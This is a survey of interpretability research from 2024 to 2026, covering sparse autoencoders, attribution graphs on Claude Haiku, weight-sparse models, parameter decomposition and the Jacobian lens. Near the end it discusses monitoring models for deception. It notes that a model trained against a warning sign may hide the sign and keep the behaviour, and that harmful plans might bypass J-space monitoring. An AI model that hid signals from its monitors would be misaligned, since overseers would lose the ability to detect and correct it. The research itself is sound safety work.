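In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the k strongest features at each token, setting the rest to zero. This avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose exactly how many features are active. Together with some other changes to training, this method left only 7% of the features dead.

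Gao and colleagues used several measures of quality because an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding anything meaningful. An infinitely large dictionary, for example, could have a separate entry for every possible set of activations. The team checked whether single features matched 61 known properties, such as a text's language or sentiment, and whether simple patterns of tokens could predict when a feature was active. A description of a feature can be too broad and still score well. An earlier automated method gave a good score to the description "stop" for a feature that responded only to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

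They also measured how much worse GPT-4 became when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its residual stream. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE would score 98.2% on the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, which takes a residual stream set to zero as its baseline. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss, so the compute comparison gives a much better idea of what is missing.

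### What the dictionaries leave out

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought the full set of features might be several orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take more computing power than it took to train the model.

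A dictionary can combine several broader features to represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would be enough to specify New York City. Someone searching the dictionary for dangerous knowledge could easily miss such a combination.

A feature's name can also make it sound more specific than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, because researchers named it after its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect the model most. That is a reasonable case for naming the feature after its main effect, but anyone using the feature to detect mentions of the bridge would still get false alarms. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 had the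 same weakness, but researchers could at least check the detectors' weights.

Even a complete dictionary of features would not remove interference from the weights between them. In the pentagon, a later neuron that responds to feature 2 also receives 0.31 of feature 1, whether or not that connection is useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such accidental connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model's general behavior rather than its behavior on single prompts.

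### Features that split and absorb one another

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in their smallest dictionary. They found three in the next and many more in the one after that. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. In Claude, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

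Bricken and colleagues considered feature splitting fairly harmless because, if the true features form clusters, a small dictionary summarizes them and a larger one adds detail. But they had no way to tell which size was right. Deep Blue's designers knew how many terms it used for rooks because they had chosen those terms.

Absorption is a more serious problem. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that seemed to respond to words beginning with a particular letter. A feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short", because a feature for "short" already represented its first letter. This follows from the sparsity penalty, which is lower when one feature is active than when two are. The general feature then has arbitrary exceptions that don't show up in its name or its strongest examples.

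More training data doesn't necessarily make an SAE better. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained with different data budgets on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In one set of results, raising the budget from 5 million to 50 million improved the recovered loss only from 97.2% to 97.7%, while the absorption score rose from 0.11 to 0.19. The paper also concludes that an SAE can work well even if its features aren't reproducible.

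Paulo and Belrose (2025) had found a similar problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and just 30% of the features appeared in every run. If an SAE's features were the parts that the model really uses, separate runs should agree much more.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

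In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with heat maps. For Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, they trained SAEs on each trained model, on versions of it with random weights, and on a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

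The researchers took 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then gave the language model texts with certain tokens marked, and it used only the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar for the trained and random networks.

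Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their one-layer model, where shuffling the weights left mainly single-token features. A feature for the word "nature" is easy to describe, and even a random network gives the word its own consistent pattern of activations. A feature can therefore get a high standard score without revealing anything about what the model has learned. This casts more doubt on the score than on the Golden Gate feature, which responds to the bridge in many languages and in photographs.

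*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) challenges SAEs more directly. On artificial data with known features, SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation but found only 9% of the true features. On real language models, the paper compares normal SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE, such as the dictionary's directions, stayed close to random. The partly random versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on detecting known properties with single features (0.69 compared with 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). SAEs can evidently get most of their score on these benchmarks without a well-chosen dictionary.

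### Simple methods that do better

An SAE could be useful even if its features aren't the model's true parts, so researchers also compared SAEs with other methods on practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each set of SAE features. In the steering test, a model had to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and a low score on any of the three lowered the overall score.

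Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, while SAE features scored about 0.17. Another method, which takes almost no training, scored about 0.24. It computes the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept, then adds that difference to the model's activations. Turning a feature up often brings in the concept but makes the answer worse, as when Claude said it was a bridge.

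*AxBench* also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference in averages scored about 0.94 and SAE features about 0.70. SAEs reached about 0.92 when the researchers chose the best feature using labelled examples instead of its description, so much of the failure came from the descriptions. But anyone with labelled examples could also train a probe, which scored higher.

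In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful requests, including ones written in styles that didn't appear in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new styles. No single SAE feature did well even on the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features did well on familiar styles but clearly worse on new ones.

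They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and this probe also did worse on the new styles. This suggests that the reconstructions had lost some of the information needed to recognise a harmful request. Training the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

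In these comparisons, researchers had already chosen the concept and collected examples of it. Templeton and colleagues had argued that SAEs are most useful when no one has done this. Researchers who choose a concept in advance can choose the wrong one. The first to study Othello-GPT looked for black and white discs, but the network represented them as "mine" and "yours". Training an SAE doesn't require choosing a concept, although the SAE may still miss the right feature.

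Their own example began with a prompt that asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but Claude claimed that it had. The researchers looked through the features that were active just before its answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they would not have thought to probe for. When they increased its activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. For a few such cases, they also subtracted activations to make directions from the same handful of examples, as *AxBench* later did with many more examples. They could not interpret these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected.

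Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) made the distinction explicit in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In *HypotheSAEs* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues used SAEs to generate hypotheses about what distinguishes groups of texts, such as headlines that attract more or fewer readers. Their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings on real data as the alternatives they tried. This result is good evidence that researchers can use SAEs to find useful hypotheses, but these hypotheses were about the texts, not about how a language model works.

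The steering results also depended on which features researchers chose. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, point out that a feature may respond to a concept yet do little to make the model write about it. When they discarded features with weak effects on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that train on labelled examples.

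Researchers were still using dictionaries of features in 2026, and Google DeepMind itself had released a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. Lin and colleagues used such dictionaries well in their study of Leela's missed checkmate, testing both their explanation and the names of some of the features. They relied partly on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

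## 2025–2026: tracing the steps of language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model, but it doesn't show which earlier features produced that feature or how the feature affects the next word. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

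### From a model to an attribution graph

The method first replaces the MLP layers, whose neurons are mostly hard to interpret, with transcoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time from a large set.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

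aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏˡaᵏ, for every layer k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷˡ is the predicted output of the MLP layer. Training sets the weights E and D. JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

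Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers gives the replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement in three ways:

1. They measure the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add this difference back as a fixed error term.
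2. They freeze the attention patterns, so that each head looks where it looked in the original model.
3. They also freeze normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each layer.

The corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

Freezing these steps makes the direct effect of one feature on another proportional to the first feature's strength. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

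A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) combines all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's total. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens.

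Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program prunes the graph by keeping the parts that most influence the output, either directly or through other features. This typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

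The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could be recalling a memorised link between the two cities, or it could be identifying the state first and then its capital.

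In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these two groups of features activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both the two-step method and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing features in Haiku itself:

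| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Haiku gives words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The feature swap is strong evidence that Haiku can use an internal representation of the state to choose a capital, because the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. It doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from this route and how much from the shortcut. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate them more strongly.

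### Planned rhymes

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model Haiku continued the poem with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

These features affected the rest of the line as well as its ending. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which leads to a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, making such a change at tokens other than the line break did not affect the last word.

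The evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes comes from changing its representation of a word it hasn't written yet, as with the future moves in Leela's network. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan its rhymes.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku uses parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5, and together the paths give 95.

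Ameisen and colleagues explain why the second path needs features for particular pairs of digits. A transcoder feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and is active only if the total passes a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, so a feature that is active for both sums equal to 5 is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.

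When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This fits the explanation. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, and by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also works outside ordinary sums. It was active in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

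When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in schools. The attribution graph for its answer showed the parallel paths instead. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it works. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition separately.

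### Why Haiku declines to answer

When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku made up a sport, sometimes chess.

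The same mechanism may explain some errors that researchers didn't induce. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named the AlexNet paper, which he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently weakened the default refusal, even though Haiku couldn't name one of his papers.

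Other tests matched the graph less well. Activating features for unknown names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Many of the changes that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those prompts. Even those examples explain only a small part of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

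Frozen attention is one reason for the failures, because a graph can show what information an attention head copied but not why the head attended to that position. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and Haiku answers "B", the option for 1945. The graph shows that information from option B led to the answer, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Such graphs also can't explain how induction heads work, which researchers had worked out in two-layer models in 2021.

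Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace what produced them. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how those words led Haiku to refuse. By default, graphs also omit inactive features, even though an answer may depend on a feature being suppressed, as in Haiku's answer about Michael Jordan.

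The transcoder's features can be too specific as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers can group features by hand to make the graph readable, but they then have to decide which differences matter.

Finally, the replacement may produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The tests in the case studies were also quite easy to pass, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect.

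### Tracing open models

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a software library that lets other researchers make attribution graphs for models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers can also use it to set features to chosen values and see how the model's output changes.

Later work found a similar route from Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. *ADAG* (2026) describes this result and tries to automate interpreting such graphs. Its program groups the parts of a graph by what affects them and what they affect, and a language model then describes each group. This could reduce human work, but researchers still need to test even fluent descriptions by intervening on the model.

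### A count stored on a curve

Attribution graphs divide a model's activity into separate features, which can be misleading when the model represents a quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Haiku receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to track how many characters are on the line and work out whether the next word will fit.

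In one example, each line could hold up to 50 characters. The current line had 42, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. One feature in the attribution graph was active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line, and another from about 45 to 65. The researchers found ten such features with overlapping ranges.

They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, and the counts lay along a twisting curve within those six dimensions. Each of the ten features pointed to a place on the curve, and combinations of two or three neighbouring features could approximate the places in between.

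Haiku stored the count along a curve rather than a single direction, although a linear probe had predicted it with an r² of 0.985. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinct, but a curve can separate them without making the activations for high counts much larger than those for low ones.

The curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. In a simplified version with a circle, suppose a count of i lies at an angle of 2i degrees and a line width of k at 2k degrees. An attention head that turns the count by another 10 degrees can compare them using

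score = cos(2i + 10° − 2k)

The score is highest when i = k − 5, so the head responds most strongly five characters before the end of a line of any width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that align the real curves in this way, each with a different offset. One head alone responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads together can distinguish them.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions affected its predictions much more at line breaks than elsewhere.

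The ten features therefore described the count fairly accurately, but Haiku represents the count as one quantity rather than ten separate things. Researchers with only the list of features would have to explain all ten and the interactions between them, a burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The number of features in a dictionary is also a poor measure of how many things a model represents, since one quantity can account for many features.

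The list still helped Gurnee and colleagues find the curve. They had first tried probes and patching without looking at the graph, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Once they knew what Haiku was counting, they could work out the shape of the curve. Finding the shape is harder for concepts without an obvious numerical scale. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, published work in May 2026 on whether SAEs can capture such shapes and on steering networks along them.

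### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can train a model to be easier to read, instead of finding a readable substitute for an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

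They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else was replaced with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on those parts.

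In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its first MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

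Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, for example, but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket, and it did. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. This is an unusually good test of a circuit because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

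Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Increasing the models' total size let Gao and colleagues make them more capable without making them harder to interpret, but they had trouble doing this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. Even in the small models, more complicated circuits had parts with several meanings.

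To study an ordinary model this way, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with additional networks that translated activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

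*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an interpretable role, which is not true of ordinary models such as AlexNet.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition keeps an ordinary model's weights but splits them into simpler pieces that add up to the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used it on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Each piece of a weight matrix W reads one direction, v, and writes to another, u:

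W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

For example, suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It is the sum of one piece whose entries are all 1.5 and another with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the input is (1, 1), W outputs (3, 3). The first piece alone gives the same output, because the second outputs zero. All four original weights affect this output, but only one of the two pieces does.

A matrix can be split into pieces in many ways, so training favors pieces that the model needs as rarely as possible. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token. The model's predictions should then stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is turned partly or fully off. Training tests random combinations and also searches for the ones that harm the predictions most. This guards against calling two pieces unnecessary just because their effects cancel when both are missing.

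Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the model used only about 10,000 in total and an average of 205 per token. Allowing for more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas features kept splitting in larger transcoders. The pieces scored about as well as transcoder features when a language model tested how consistently each one responded to one kind of text.

The decomposition also covers attention. Kamath and colleagues had extended attribution graphs to attention patterns in 2025, but Gao and colleagues note that this rarely gives simple circuits, because the computation is spread over several heads. In the decomposition, a piece of an attention layer's weights can span all its heads. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues found pairs of pieces that work together across heads to attend to the previous token.

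In Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, researchers edited a language model component that responds to the eyes in text faces such as ":)". They changed its output to promote the letter "o", and the model then completed the faces with a surprised mouth. The edit required no further training and had fairly small side effects, though retraining the model still worked somewhat better.

The pieces don't yet reproduce the whole model reliably. With all of them switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces predicted to matter, it did as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training, depending on the cut-off. Its predictions remained fairly good after a short search for damaging combinations of the other pieces, but broke down after a longer one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition needn't withstand every such search,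 but they haven't established how much it should withstand.

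## 2025–2026: reading internal states as words, and auditing models with them

Attribution graphs take hours to understand and often don't give researchers a clear answer. To find out before a release whether its new model deceives people, a company needs readings of the model's internal states that are good enough to reveal a problem, even if they don't explain most of how the model works.

### Useful readings or full understanding?

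In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this more modest aim in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year, the team had shifted from reverse-engineering networks to problems that directly affect the safety of future AI. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that nobody can measure yet. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the reasoning a model writes out, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

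The team's own experience supported this advice, since an ordinary linear probe had beaten its SAEs at detecting harmful requests. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), gave another example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, simple steering of the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

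Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argued for full understanding of models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). An honest model and one that only pretends to be honest may behave identically in every test, so developers can't always tell from behaviour which one they have. Gao compares partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which can suggest a misleading picture that a proper debugger would correct at once. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

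Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding too. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they have devised. He points out that the 2022 circuit for choosing a name had more than two dozen attention heads and left the MLP layers unexplained, while the sparse models' circuits explain roughly similar behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But those models were trained to be readable. Gao also concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

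One reply to Gao's post argues that it is. A model contains much of the world's detail, which is more than a person can hold in their head. Looking up one part at a time doesn't solve this, because hidden structure elsewhere could change what that part does and make the answer wrong. Backup heads, which take over when researchers remove other attention heads, show that this happens.

Another reply describes a weakness of partial readings, which is that a model trained until a warning sign disappears may learn to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that a field that judges its methods only by their performance on practical tasks will keep those that score well, even if they produce no understanding. These are good reasons to continue both kinds of research. The two sides disagree more about what is achievable than about what to work on, since the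 person who called full understanding unattainable also likes most of the ambitious projects.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A transformer already contains a way to turn activations into words, in the output weights, W_U, that produce its logits. The logit lens applies these weights to the residual stream h at an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the usual rescaling of the stream before the output. The result is a ranked list of tokens, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The method needs no training, but it relies on a direction meaning the same thing in every layer, which is a poor assumption for layers far from the output.

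Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one token affects the final layer's residual stream at that token and every later one. They then averaged the results:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

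lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Each entry in J_ℓ measures how fast one number in the final stream changes when one number at layer ℓ rises slightly. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

The lens averages slopes over prompts because a slope from a single prompt mixes what a direction generally means with how the model uses it in that prompt. Suppose that on a question about a spider's legs, a small step in some direction raises the logit for "8" by 2 and for "spider" by 1. On three other prompts, the same step raises "spider" by 2, 1 and 2 but has no effect on "8". The averages are 0.5 for "8" and 1.5 for "spider", so the lens associates the direction mainly with "spider".

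Including later tokens also matters because a model often computes something long before it would output the word for it. One question required the model to identify the planet Mars before answering "red". As the layers progressed, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output from each layer, gave "red" from 38% of the way through and left out the intermediate steps.

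The J-lens takes little compute to use: each reading needs one matrix multiplication per layer. It was better than the other two lenses at finding known intermediate steps, even when the researchers averaged over only 10 prompts, but its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Swapping a word the model hasn't written

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variation. The researchers tested, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether this small part affects what a model reports and how it reasons.

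In one test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens listed "Soccer". When they swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, Claude answered "Rugby".

A similar swap changed the result of reasoning that Claude didn't write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

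The "spider" direction might have worked only because it partly overlapped with the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. In Opus 4.5, the results of each step of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also reached the top of the list in the right order (21, 42, 49).

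These swaps show that J-lens directions can control an answer, but other directions might do so just as well. The researchers therefore found concepts in the activations without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They split each of these concept directions into a J-space part and a remainder, and tried swapping each part separately:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
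|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the concept's variation in the first task and 10–15% in the second. Even the rest seems to have its effect through J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, success with the rest fell to zero in the first task and to 6% in the second. These experiments are much stronger evidence than a readable list of words, because they compare the J-space directions with other directions that carry the same concept.

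Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several parts of the model use the same direction. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers gave the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Number swaps worked worst. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or the J-lens directions for number tokens may not match the ones the model uses.

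### What survives when researchers suppress J-space

Claude uses some information without going through J-space. The researchers showed it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

They found the same difference with line lengths, which Haiku stores along a curve, as earlier work had shown. When Claude was just continuing a text with fixed line widths, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect where Claude broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

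The researchers removed the 10 strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers to see what else depends on J-space. They kept the directions for words that Claude was already likely to write next, so that they wouldn't simply block its answer. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, on judging sentiment and grammar, and on finding answers in a passage. On summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets, it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5.

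Claude's performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the explanation that J-space holds intermediate results, since a model that writes a result down can read it back later. It also means reading a model's written reasoning and reading its J-space can complement each other.

### What the J-lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as an imperfect approximation. It can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (slipping instructions to a model through text it reads) appears as two words. The lists don't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who also don't know whether the early layers look empty because of the model itself or because the lens fails there.

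The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter J-space, or how to predict which tasks will need J-space. A harmful behaviour might bypass J-space if the model has been trained on it enough, as continuing a Spanish text does. The researchers therefore don't claim that monitoring J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan.

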